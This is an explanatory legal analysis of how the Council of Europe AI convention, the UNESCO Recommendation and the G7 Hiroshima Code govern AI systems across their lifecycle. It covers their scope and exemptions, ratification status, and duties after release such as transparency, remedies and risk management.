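# Deployment obligations in the Council of Europe AI convention, the UNESCO Recommendation and the G7 Hiroshima Code

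## What the AI lifecycle is and which international texts cover it

The lifecycle of an artificial intelligence (AI) system runs from first planning through release and use to retirement. A government can limit its rules to the making of a model, which means the training run, in which a developer uses many specialised chips to fit the model to data, and perhaps the sale of those chips. It can also regulate the model's release and use by others. Three international texts take this wider approach and apply to the whole lifecycle. The oldest is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) (the Recommendation), which UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced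 AI Systems* (the Code). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, followed with a treaty, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) (the Convention).

Rules on training have a practical advantage: few companies can afford the computing power to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a regulator has only a few companies to watch. But training determines only part of what a model will later do. A user who connects a text-writing model to a browser, a code interpreter or a firm's payment software has a system that can act, though the developer may have tested only its ability to answer questions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can add a skill or weaken a safeguard. Wide use can also expose faults that testing misses. If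 a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Customers who give it a million tasks a day will meet the fault about ten times daily.

The G7 Code asks developers to test for effects of this kind. Its list of risks includes the effects of tool use, such as the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure, and the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. Rules on use do not replace rules on development, because once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies, and a duty that starts at release may come too late. A lifecycle approach lets rule-makers place a duty at whichever stage suits the risk, but the duties then fall on a far larger and more varied group than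 the few people who train frontier models.

### The stages of the lifecycle

The Convention uses the word "lifecycle" throughout, but none of its articles defines it. The closest thing to a definition is in paragraph 15 of the Explanatory Report, a commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published alongside the treaty. The commentary helps readers understand the Convention but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. Paragraph 15 gives eight examples of activities within the lifecycle, which this section illustrates with a hypothetical software company that builds a system to help a city's welfare office sort benefit applications.

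The lifecycle begins with planning and design, when the company and the city settle what the system is for and which decisions it must leave to staff. Data collection and processing comes next, when somebody gathers past applications, cleans them and removes what the system should not see. The third activity is development, which the drafters take to include both building a model and fine-tuning an existing one for a specific task. A company that adapts another firm's model is therefore as much a part of the lifecycle as the firm that trained it. Testing, verification and validation follow, to check that the system works as specified and suits its purpose.

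The other four activities concern release and what follows. The company supplies the system, which the drafters describe as making it "available for use". The city deploys the system by putting it into use. Staff operate it and monitor it for errors. Finally, the city retires the system, which it can decide to do at any point during operation. The drafters list supply and deployment separately, which makes sense because different bodies often do them. In EU law, the "provider" develops a system or model and places it on the market, and the "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. For the duties in these three texts, the deployment stage runs from the decision to release a system until its retirement.

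The activities do not follow a fixed order. The drafters note that they often overlap or repeat, and that they may "start all over again" after substantial changes in the system or its intended use. If the welfare office starts using its sorting tool to flag applicants for suspected fraud, the purpose is new even though nobody has retrained the tool, and the planning and testing for the old purpose no longer cover it. The same reasoning could apply to a customer who gives a chatbot control of a computer. The commentary has no test for when a change is substantial, so much would depend on how national authorities interpret "substantial".

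The drafters left the list open because the relevant activities vary with the type of technology and change over time. They wanted to cover "any and all activities" from design to retirement, whoever carries them out, and added that the word "within" in the phrase "activities within the lifecycle" has no limiting effect. An earlier draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), was worded more narrowly and applied to the "design, development, use and decommissioning" of AI systems. Under that closed list, a lawyer could argue about whether a customer's fine-tuning counts as development or use, or whether selling a system counts as either. The final wording avoids most of these disputes and keeps the four words only in a preamble passage on digital literacy. However, the Convention exempts some research on systems that are not yet available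 for use, which raises a question about models that a developer uses only internally.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly high-income countries. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations now use its definitions of an AI system and of the lifecycle. Article 2 of the Convention takes its definition of an AI system from the version the OECD agreed in November 2023: a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which may influence physical or virtual surroundings. The eight activities also draw on the OECD's work but do not match it exactly. The OECD (2024) merges supply and deployment into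 one phase, "make available for use/deploy". It also has no counterpart to the sentence about starting over after a substantial change, which the Convention's drafters inserted between two sentences that closely follow the OECD's wording.

The definition covers AI systems, whereas most discussion of frontier AI concerns models. A model is the trained component of a system, which also includes the surrounding software, tools and instructions. The Convention's commentary treats model building as one part of developing a system, so a rule that applies throughout a system's life will also cover the tools that users attach to a model after release.

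The UNESCO Recommendation defines the life cycle more broadly still. Paragraph 2(b) covers research, design, development, deployment and use, as well as maintenance, operation, trade, financing, monitoring and evaluation, validation, end-of-use, disassembly and termination. Trade and financing are not among the Convention's eight examples, although its open list might well cover them. The Recommendation also defines "AI actors" as everyone involved in at least one stage, including end-users, universities and business enterprises, so an investor who funds a model and a student who types a question into it are both AI actors. A definition this broad is more workable in a voluntary text than in one that courts have to apply.

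The Code has the shortest list of stages, naming only "design, development, deployment and use" and omitting retirement. Organisations are meant to carry out its actions at each stage where they apply. The Code also covers only "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". (A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many tasks, and a generative system produces text, images or other content.) A simple credit-scoring program could fall under the Convention or the Recommendation, but not under the Code.

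### Who adopted the three texts, and for whom

The Convention is a treaty addressed to states and to the EU, and it concerns AI only where AI might interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters wanted to make existing obligations work for AI, not to regulate the technology as such or create new human rights. The preamble recognises the text as a framework that later instruments may supplement, which is why a reader interested in frontier models might consult it. According to the Council of Europe's overview, work started in 2019, when an ad hoc committee examined whether such a treaty was feasible, and a successor committee took over the drafting in 2022. The negotiators included the 46 member states, the EU and eleven other states, among them Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States, with 68 representatives of civil society and industry as observers. The Council's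 Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

UNESCO's Recommendation is a standard that member states are to apply "on a voluntary basis", by legislation or other means. UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, commissioned it in November 2019 and adopted it in Paris on 23 November 2021. By UNESCO's account, 193 member states adopted it by acclamation, meaning without a counted vote. It addresses states both as users of AI and as regulators, and it also offers ethical guidance to every AI actor. UN News (2021) quoted UNESCO's then chief, Audrey Azoulay, as saying that the organisation would ask its members to report regularly on their progress. The Recommendation has by far the widest support of the three texts, and its voluntary character may well have helped, since states agree more readily to measures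 they can decline to carry out.

The Code is voluntary guidance that the G7 issued on 30 October 2023, together with the guiding principles on which it rests. The process that produced it is named after Hiroshima, the Japanese city that hosted the G7 summit that year. The Code sets out eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, which may be companies, universities, public bodies or civil society groups. It builds on the OECD's AI Principles. The G7 governments describe it as something to follow while they "develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", which suggests a stopgap, and they expect to update it over time.

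The later texts took account of the earlier ones. The Convention's commentary lists the OECD Principles, the Recommendation and the Code among the instruments the negotiators considered, which partly explains why the texts use overlapping language on the lifecycle.

### Signing, ratifying and the difference between state and company duties

Of the three texts, only the Convention needs ratification, which news reports often confuse with signature. Under the definitions of the Council of Europe's Treaty Office, a state that signs a treaty expresses its interest and its intention to join. Signature does not oblige the state to carry out the treaty, but the state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. Ratification is the later act by which the state gives its definitive consent. The state becomes a Party, with the full set of duties, only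 when the treaty is in force for it.

The Convention is not in force. Under Article 30, five signatories have to ratify first, and at least three of them must be member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* entry showed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026. Fifteen were member states of the Council, the sixteenth was the EU, and the rest were Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the second to do so on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council of Europe's list for November, as it stood on the 26th, had no further ratification. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so three more ratifications are necessary, two of them from member states.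 The Convention would then enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If all three arrived before the end of December 2026, that day would be 1 April 2027. (The Council's overview page already lists the EU under "Parties", which is premature by the Treaty Office's own definition.)

Entry into force would still not put a duty on any company. A typical article of the Convention begins "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures", and the Party is a state or the EU. Article 8, for example, obliges Parties to have adequate transparency requirements in place, including on the identification of AI-generated content. If a firm sells an image generator in a country that has joined, and nothing marks the images as artificial, the firm has not broken the Convention. It has broken national law if that law requires a mark. If the country has done nothing on the matter,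 the state may be in breach of the Convention, but the firm has done nothing unlawful.

States also have some choice in how they meet such duties. The drafters describe the protection of human rights as an "obligation of result", meaning that a Party chooses its own means as long as the outcome conforms. For private companies not acting on behalf of a public authority, the commentary accepts administrative or even voluntary measures, although the duty to address the risks is itself binding. Companies in two countries that have ratified the same text can therefore face rules of very different strength.

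The Code is addressed directly to companies but has no legal force. Under the Code, states "must abide by" their obligations under international human rights law, while private sector activities "should be in line with" United Nations and OECD guidelines for business. A developer that endorses the Code and then stops monitoring its released models has broken a public commitment, but it has not broken the law unless a government has made that commitment legally binding.

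## What the Council of Europe convention covers and whom it binds

Articles 2 and 3 set the Convention's scope. Article 2 defines an AI system. Article 3 separates the activities to which governments must apply the whole treaty from those where they have a choice, and excludes others.

### What counts as an AI system

Article 2 adopts the OECD's broad definition of an AI system. In its commentary, the Council of Europe contrasts AI with simpler software that only carries out rules written by people. A welfare office's spreadsheet that rejects every applicant above a set income is not an AI system, but a tool that learned from past cases to rank new applicants is. Under Article 2, AI systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment, so a tool that stopped learning at release still counts. Parties may add detail to the definition in national law, but they may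 not narrow it.

The Convention applies only where AI could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI system that sorts potatoes by size fits the definition in Article 2 but will rarely meet this condition. The commentary lists settings where the drafters expected problems, including welfare benefits, credit checks, recruitment, criminal justice, asylum and targeted advertising. The treaty has no list of high-risk uses. Early drafts set levels of risk, but the negotiators soon dropped them. Under Article 1(2), Parties instead adjust their measures to the severity and probability of harm.

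No article mentions models, so the Convention has no threshold for a model's abilities or for the computing power used to train it. It covers a developer through the systems that contain its model, such as a chat service. In principle the lifecycle includes training, as part of developing a system, but the Convention exempts much of the research done before anyone makes a system available.

### Public authorities and those who act for them

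Under Article 3(1)(a), each Party must apply the Convention to AI activities "undertaken by public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". Parties have no choice of method here. The drafters understood "public authority" to mean any public-law body at any level, from a municipality to a supranational organisation, and any private person exercising official powers. The EU is joining the Convention, so the clause would cover its agencies.

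The treaty's rules for public authorities also cover their contractors. The commentary mentions companies that work under contract to a public authority, companies that provide public services, and public procurement. When a software company builds and runs a sorting tool for a city's welfare office, the state must apply the whole treaty to that work, but the looser private-sector clause governs the sale of the same tool to a private lender.

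General-purpose products fit this division less well. A city that gives its staff a commercial chatbot is using AI as a public authority, so Article 3(1)(a) covers that use. It is much less clear that the developer acted on the city's behalf, since it trained the chatbot for millions of customers before the city signed up. The mention of procurement suggests that the city must at least consider the Convention's requirements when it buys. It could then write those requirements into its contract with the developer, as far as its bargaining power allows.

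Article 33 also allows federal states to join with a reservation that respects the division of powers between the central government and their constituent states. The Convention must still apply to the central government. But on matters that the constituent states control and that the constitution does not oblige them to legislate on, the central government need only inform them of the treaty's provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. In a country whose states or provinces run the police and the welfare offices, this could remove many sensitive uses from the binding part of the treaty. Article 34 permits no other reservation. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch treaty database's Council of Europe entry showed no signatory with an Article 33 reservation, though the United States, Canada and Switzerland could still make one when they ratify.

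### Private companies and the choice each Party makes

Article 3(1)(b) covers what companies do on their own account. Each Party must "address risks and impacts" from this activity in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must also declare whether it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, including the rules on transparency, remedies and risk management, or take "other appropriate measures". It may amend the declaration at any time.

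A Party that chooses other measures, which may be voluntary, must still act. Under paragraph 29 of the commentary, acknowledging a risk is not enough. Article 3 also forbids Parties to use this option to cut back their existing human rights obligations, so a state that must protect people from abuse by companies under another treaty keeps that obligation. Article 24 requires every Party to report, within two years of joining and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public bodies and private companies.

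Norway and Ukraine have chosen differently. Norway declared on 5 September 2024, the day the treaty opened for signature, that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine declared on signing in May 2025 that it would take other appropriate measures. Each declaration deals with the matter in one sentence, and neither names a law. (The EU's declaration does name one, the EU AI Act.)

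Suppose Norway and Ukraine have both ratified, and a recruitment firm in each country uses AI to reject job applicants in a way that significantly affects their rights. Norway would need measures giving rejected applicants enough information to contest the decision and a way to complain to an authority, because Article 14 would extend to the firm. Ukraine could rely on official guidance for employers or a voluntary code for firms, if it could show that this dealt with the risk.

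The practical difference between Norway's and Ukraine's methods may be smaller than this example suggests. Paragraph 20 of the commentary accepts guidance, circulars and industry agreements as ways of carrying out the Convention generally, so Norway could also meet some of its duties by fairly soft means. The advantage of Norway's method is that a court, a journalist or another Party can check the government's work against a list of specific results. Ukraine's work is measured against the Convention's general purpose, a standard that is much harder to fail.

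Neither declaration has legal effect yet, because neither country has ratified. In October 2026 the Dutch database showed declarations from only three of the 21 signatories, and the rest may wait until they ratify to choose a method. The database does not yet show which method the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan or Canada would use.

### How the negotiators arrived at the private-sector clause

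The first public drafts applied to both public and private actors. In mid-2023 the United States proposed what negotiators called an opt-in model, under which a state would have duties concerning private companies only if it made a declaration to that effect. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) quotes the proposed wording, which says a state "may" declare how far the Convention applies beyond AI that the state, or somebody acting for it, designs, develops and uses. The EU preferred an opt-out model, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them.

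The American position had domestic causes, according to Hoxtell (2025) in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, which draws on interviews about the talks. Congress had not settled on an approach to AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. Its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. A treaty duty to regulate companies would have committed the United States to rules that no statute supported. Critics were not persuaded. Tech Policy Press' *Time for an International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that the United States had helped lead the drafting of the OECD AI Principles, which the United Kingdom and Japan also endorsed, and that those principles made no distinction between the public and private sectors. The comparison is fair but limited, because the OECD principles are not binding and governments will endorse more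 in a non-binding text than in a treaty.

The talks stalled at the plenary meeting of 23 to 26 January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, proposed a compromise, which National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* describes as a time-limited opt-out from certain obligations. Civil society groups opposed both a company exemption and an opt-out. Before the last plenary in March, dozens of them signed an open letter, reproduced in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, warning that the draft risked giving companies "a free pass".

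Hoxtell's study calls the resulting clause the opt-in model, while Javadi's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* calls it an opt-out. Neither label quite fits, because a state can decline to apply Chapters II to VI to companies but must still address private-sector risks. The American proposal of 2023 would have allowed a state to say nothing about companies. The adopted text makes the declaration compulsory, which Hoxtell credits to the Commission.

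Before the ministers adopted the text, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) warmly welcomed the treaty but concluded that "introducing a differentiated approach for the private sector creates a significant loophole", because private entities develop and deploy many AI systems. It unanimously called on member states to apply the treaty to companies in full when they ratify. Industry's behaviour lends this criticism some support. Hoxtell found that company representatives gave little input once they saw that the treaty would create no direct obligations for them, and that their attendance at plenaries dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft.

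Germany, France, Spain and several other EU governments defended the clause because they thought a treaty with many members was worth more than a demanding one that few states would join. They conceded little domestically, because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway. Javadi adds that without the option, the United States might have left the talks. Another argument for the clause is durability. The Council of Europe's earlier treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention, has stayed relevant for decades, which Hoxtell attributes to its reliance on general principles instead of particular technologies. The drafters also expected governments that choose other measures to develop their approach over time, and PACE hoped that reports and peer pressure would encourage them to do so.

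The negotiators softened the clause largely to keep the United States on board, but so far this seems to have achieved little. Hoxtell judged in November 2025 that the country was "highly unlikely" to ratify under the Trump administration, which had by then rescinded the Biden order. The softer clause might still help secure ratification by the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, which backed the American position and later signed, but none of the three had ratified by late November 2026.

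### National security and defence

The Convention excludes national defence but lets each Party choose whether to apply it to national security activities. Article 3(4) places matters of national defence outside the treaty's scope. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work altogether. Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests.

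A Party may exempt national security activities from the Convention on the understanding that they respect international law, including human rights law, and the Party's democratic institutions. According to the commentary, human rights treaties usually require a security measure that interferes with rights to have a basis in law, and the measure must also be necessary and proportionate where those treaties require it. A Party that leaves its intelligence services out of the Convention would still have to meet these requirements wherever another treaty imposes them.

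Paragraph 32 of the commentary covers "dual use" systems, which serve both security and other purposes. The exemption applies to anyone doing the work, including private contractors, but only so far as the work relates to national security. If an intelligence agency and a city police force license the same language model, a Party may exempt the agency's work on foreign spies, but the police force's use of the model in burglary cases remains covered. Under the commentary, ordinary law enforcement stays within the treaty, even when it concerns threats to public security, unless national security interests are at stake. Similarly, supplying a model to an intelligence service does not exempt the developer's commercial version. No article defines national security interests, so each government will initially decide for itself what they include, often out of public view.

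The two main negotiators, the United States and the European Commission, reversed roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses, Hoxtell reports. They argued that governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, could then not join without accepting limits on those uses. The Commission could not agree because EU member states, which had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, gave it no mandate to include the subject in the Convention. Civil society groups failed to prevent the exemption but secured the reference to international human rights law. PACE had asked for such a condition to cover national defence as well. Article 3(4) contains none, although the commentary notes that international law still applies to military AI.

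### Research and development before release

The research exemption is the main clause determining which stages of the AI lifecycle the Convention covers. Under Article 3(3), the treaty does not apply to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless developers carry out testing or similar activities in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

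While the company's engineers train the welfare tool on invented case files, the Convention does not apply to their work. If they run a trial that decides real people's claims, the Convention applies to the trial even though the tool is still unreleased. Once the city can use the finished tool, the Convention also reaches the earlier work, because under paragraph 34 of the commentary, systems that result from exempt research must in principle comply with it, "including in regard to their design and development". If the case files included too few disabled applicants, the company's choice of training data would come within the Convention at that point, but it would never have done so if the company had abandoned the project.

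The Convention therefore covers release and use more firmly than development. A developer that plans to release its system has a reason to design it with the rules in mind, since the design will matter after release. That incentive does much less to prevent harm before release. If a system under test broke into someone else's computers, a Party could argue that the test had the potential to interfere with rights and so fell within the treaty. A company that failed to protect an unreleased model from theft would be harder to bring under the treaty, because poor security is not obviously a form of testing. The clause also leaves unclear who must have access before a system counts as available, so a company's internal use of an unreleased model is a hard case.

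Some provisions apply despite the exemption. Article 13 calls on Parties to enable controlled environments in which developers can test AI under official supervision. Article 25(2) requires Parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that have arisen in research. A government that learned of a dangerous result in an unreleased system would have some duty to tell other Parties, although "as appropriate" leaves it room to withhold the information. Article 25 does not require the company that developed the system to tell the government about the result.

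The negotiators fought less over this clause than over companies or national security. According to Hoxtell, civil society groups wanted clear obligations across the whole lifecycle and warned that harmful systems could otherwise be developed without scrutiny. Some also asked for mandatory impact assessments at the design stage. Officials feared that rules on research would stifle innovation and wanted the treaty to focus on use, where they thought risks to rights materialise. This view is reasonable for a benefits tool, which cannot turn down a claim until someone uses it. It is less convincing for a system that can act on computer networks while its developer is still testing it.

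### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

In late November 2026 the Convention was still three ratifications short of entering into force. Ten signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, signed on the opening day in September 2024. Another eleven signed over the next 21 months, most recently Albania on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Ratification has been slower. The EU ratified 20 months after signing. Norway, which promised on the opening day to apply the treaty's chapters to companies, had still not ratified more than two years later.

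A 2026 presentation by the Council of Europe counts "all G7 members" among the signatories. This is true only if the EU's signature stands for France, Germany and Italy, because no EU member state has signed in its own name. The lack of separate EU signatures also narrows the route to entry into force, because two of the three missing ratifications must come from Council of Europe member states. Unless an EU country signs separately, those two must come from the 14 member states that have signed but not ratified, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine as well as very small states like Andorra and San Marino.

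Some web pages wrongly report that the Convention has been in force since 2025. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) states that the treaty had enough ratifications, including those of the United Kingdom, France and Norway, and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. None of the three had ratified it, and France had not signed it. The treaty's entry in the Dutch database shows no ratification before the EU's.

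The delay also keeps out states that took no part in the negotiations. Under Article 31 of the Council of Europe treaty, they can join only after it has entered into force, and only if every existing Party agrees to invite them. Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea were among the countries that had expressed interest in becoming observers. They will have to wait for the three missing ratifications before they can ask to join. Article 35 allows a Party to withdraw at any time, with effect a little over three months after it gives notice.

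## What the Council of Europe convention requires once a system is in use

Articles 4 to 16 contain the Convention's main duties, and nearly all of them continue after a system's release. They bind the Party, so they affect a welfare office or a software company only through its government's laws, guidance or inspections. How much the government must do depends mostly on the verb in each article.

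Most of the articles open with "shall adopt or maintain measures". The word "maintain" lets a Party count laws it already has. The Explanatory Report, the Council of Europe's commentary on the convention, says in paragraph 17 that existing measures may be as sufficient as new ones, and gives data protection and anti-discrimination law as examples. A country with strong general laws could therefore ratify and change very little, provided it had first examined how AI affects rights in each setting. The commentary is not binding, but it is the most detailed official explanation of the articles.

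The wording of the Council of Europe (2024) treaty varies a good deal after the opening phrase. The table ranks the expressions from strongest to weakest.

| Wording | Where it appears | What a Party would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| "shall ensure" | 15(1) procedural safeguards | The safeguards are available to the people affected |
| "measures to ensure" | 4 human rights, 8 transparency and oversight, 9 accountability, 11 privacy, 14 remedies | Measures exist that can achieve the result |
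| "measures for" or "measures to respect" | 7 dignity and autonomy, 16(1) and (2) risk management | Measures exist; for Article 16, with the listed content |
| "seek to ensure", "with a view to ensuring" | 5(1) democratic institutions, 10(1) equality, 15(2) notice of AI use, 16(3) response to harm | A serious attempt |
| "shall assess the need" | 16(4) bans and moratoriums | An assessment, whatever its conclusion |
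| "as appropriate", "promote", "is called upon" | 12 reliability, 13 supervised testing | That it considered the matter |

The ranking is only a rough guide, because a provision with a strong verb can still require little. Article 8 obliges a Party to ensure that "adequate" transparency requirements are in place, but the Party largely decides what is adequate. Article 14 obliges it to ensure that remedies are available, but only to the extent that its other international obligations already require them.

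Even the strongest wording probably does not amount to a guarantee against harm. The drafters describe the protection of human rights as an obligation of result. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this cannot be right if the result is the absence of harm, since human rights law does not treat every harm as a breach. A breach depends on whether the state knew or should have known about the risk, and whether it could reasonably have done more. On this view, a Party has not automatically broken Article 4 when a bank's faulty scoring tool unlawfully turns down a borrower, though its position would be much worse if its regulator had known about the fault for a year.

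### Transparency, oversight and accountability

Transparency under Article 8 means that the people who build and run a system, and where necessary the people it affects, can understand how it generally works and makes decisions. The drafters suggest recording where the training data came from, how the developer trained and tested the system, and how the developer addressed the risks. They also discuss explaining particular outputs, which they consider crucial in fields such as health care, immigration and criminal justice. An operator in these fields might list the factors the system uses.

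Such a list is easy to produce for a tool that scores benefit applications on twelve fields of a form but much harder for a large language model, as the drafters accepted. Even a system's designers often cannot trace exactly how it reached an output, so transparency is a matter of degree and depends on the state of the art. Parties must also balance it against trade secrets, privacy and national security. For a general-purpose chatbot, a Party could probably satisfy this part of Article 8 by requiring the developer to publish the system's purpose, known limitations and test results.

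Article 8 also mentions identifying AI-generated content, a reference the negotiators added in the December 2023 draft. The commentary refers to labels and watermarks (recognisable signals embedded in the output), provided the techniques are available and of "proven effectiveness". A Party could therefore delay requiring text watermarks if it doubted they would survive paraphrasing.

The second half of Article 8, on oversight, deals more with what happens after release. Paragraph 63 of the commentary describes oversight as the ways of monitoring, evaluating and guiding AI activities. Its many examples include audits, certification, data protection authorities, consumer agencies, impact assessments and "continuous monitoring of current developing capabilities and auditing". This last example is close to the concern that a model's abilities may only become clear, or may grow, once customers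 have it. But these are things oversight "could also include", so a Party that audited how city offices use AI and never looked at what the underlying models can do would not break Article 8 for that reason alone. Protection for whistleblowers inside AI companies is also optional, described as "one option, in some cases". The wording on human oversight is slightly stronger, since the drafters encourage Parties to make sure that it is effective throughout the lifecycle.

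Article 9 requires parties to have measures that ensure accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts. The drafters have in mind civil and criminal liability, administrative procedures and specific duties on operators. Paragraph 68 calls for clear lines of responsibility, so that a decision can be traced to a particular person or organisation.

Assigning responsibility is harder when several organisations are involved. If the welfare office's sorting tool wrongly cuts off a claimant, the city can blame the software company, the software company can blame the developer of the model it adapted, and the developer can point out that it never tested the model on benefit claims. Article 9 does not settle which of them should pay, but the law must let the claimant hold at least one of them responsible. A Party could comply by making the city liable for everything and letting it recover the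 money from its suppliers, or by making whoever caused the fault liable.

### Reliability and security

Article 12 is the weakest of the articles on how systems perform in use. Each Party must take measures "as appropriate" to "promote" reliability, and these "could include" requirements on quality and security throughout the lifecycle. Endorsing a technical standard and encouraging companies to follow it would count as a measure under this wording.

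The commentary is considerably more demanding than the article. Under paragraph 85, measures should address robustness, safety, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things. Under paragraph 87, they should aim to make AI systems "secure and safe by design", and those responsible should prioritise safety and security as core requirements throughout the lifecycle. For a system in use, this would presumably mean repairing newly discovered weaknesses and watching for attacks, as a software supplier does now. The drafters also saw that publishing standards may not be enough, so measures may include giving the people concerned reliable information about whether companies follow the standards in practice. Assurance schemes can help with "more open-ended risks" for which rules give little guidance.

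The Report is not binding, so a Party can treat all of this as advice. Whether a security failure triggers a stronger duty depends on what the attacker takes. If an intruder copies users' conversations from a chatbot service, the case falls under Article 11, which requires Parties to have measures to ensure that personal data is protected. If the intruder copies only the model, the case falls mainly under Article 12, although the theft of a very capable model might do far more damage in the long run.

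### Remedies, procedural safeguards and notice

Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI. The drafters' reason was that people harmed by an AI system may not know one was involved, or may lack the information to challenge it because the system is opaque and its operator holds the facts. The article adds three kinds of measures to support these remedies. First, relevant information about the system and its use must be documented, given to the bodies entitled to see it and, "where appropriate and applicable", given to the people affected. Second, that information must be sufficient for them to contest a decision the system made or "substantially informed". Third, they must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

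Suppose the welfare office's tool gives each application a score, and a caseworker reads the score before deciding. A claimant who loses her benefits should be able to learn enough about the score to challenge it, but each Party has discretion over two thresholds that could prevent this. Under paragraph 101 of the commentary, the new duties on information apply only to AI systems that can significantly affect human rights, and each Party decides which ones these are. Under paragraph 102, a Party also has discretion to define "substantially informed". If caseworkers follow the score in 98 cases out of 100, most people would agree that it substantially informs their decisions, but a government could argue that it does not because caseworkers are free to disagree with it.

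Stoyanova objects that these thresholds divide harms into ordinary and significant ones, whereas human rights law requires a remedy even for minor interferences and varies only how thorough the procedure must be. The objection is sound for the added duties, but it doesn't follow that anyone would lose protection, because Article 14's general duty to provide remedies has no such threshold and Article 21 prevents the Convention from cutting back existing rights. A claimant with a minor grievance would keep any remedy she already had, but she would not get the extra information that might help her use it.

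The first public drafts gave individuals rights, including the right to access relevant records, to have human review and to know that they were dealing with an AI system. The July 2023 draft removed these rights, and the adopted text sets out only duties for states.

Article 15(1) is the only place in these articles where a Party simply "shall ensure" something. Where an AI system significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights, the people affected must have effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights in accordance with the applicable law. The reference to applicable law means that existing guarantees must continue to work when AI is involved. If the law entitles a claimant to a hearing before she loses her benefits, the city cannot skip the hearing because a tool has already produced an answer.

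According to paragraph 103 of the commentary, where AI makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, the guarantees should include human oversight, such as review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the system should respond to its human operator and work within built-in constraints that it cannot override. The people who oversee it should have the necessary competence, training and authority.

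Payment software that rejects any stop order without a staff member's approval would be a constraint of this kind, because the software enforces the limit whatever the model produces. An instruction to a language model to ask for permission before it stops a payment does not qualify, since the model may fail to follow it. Such constraints are among the most concrete safety ideas in the commentary, and they would suit AI agents, which act through tools, particularly well. But the drafters attached them to decisions that affect people's rights, so a coding agent with access to a company's servers would fall outside the passage unless its actions amounted to such a decision.

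Article 15(2) is much softer. Each Party "shall seek to ensure that, as appropriate for the context", people who interact with an AI system are told that they are not dealing with a human. According to the commentary, the aim is to prevent manipulation and deception, and a chatbot on a government website would likely trigger the duty. The drafters did not intend to cover cases where the notice would defeat the system's purpose, as in some police operations, or where the use of AI is obvious. Obviousness is an awkward test for modern chatbots, because a user who opens an app advertised as an AI companion knows in one sense what it is but may still come to treat it as a person after several months of conversation.

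### Risk management under Article 16

Article 16 comes closest to a continuing safety regime. It requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose, by considering actual and potential impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under paragraph 2, these measures must take account of a system's context and intended use and of the severity and probability of its impacts. They must apply "iteratively" throughout the lifecycle and include monitoring for harm and documentation of the risks and how they are managed.

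Two items on the list are weaker than the others because they apply only "where appropriate". These are the duties to consider the views of people whose rights are at stake and to require testing before first use and after significant modification. As a result, the duty to monitor a system in use is firmer than the duty to test it before anyone uses it. This order of priorities makes more sense in a treaty that covers everything from spelling correctors to asylum decisions, most of which need no formal test, than it would for medicines or aircraft. But the article does not identify the systems for which testing is always appropriate.

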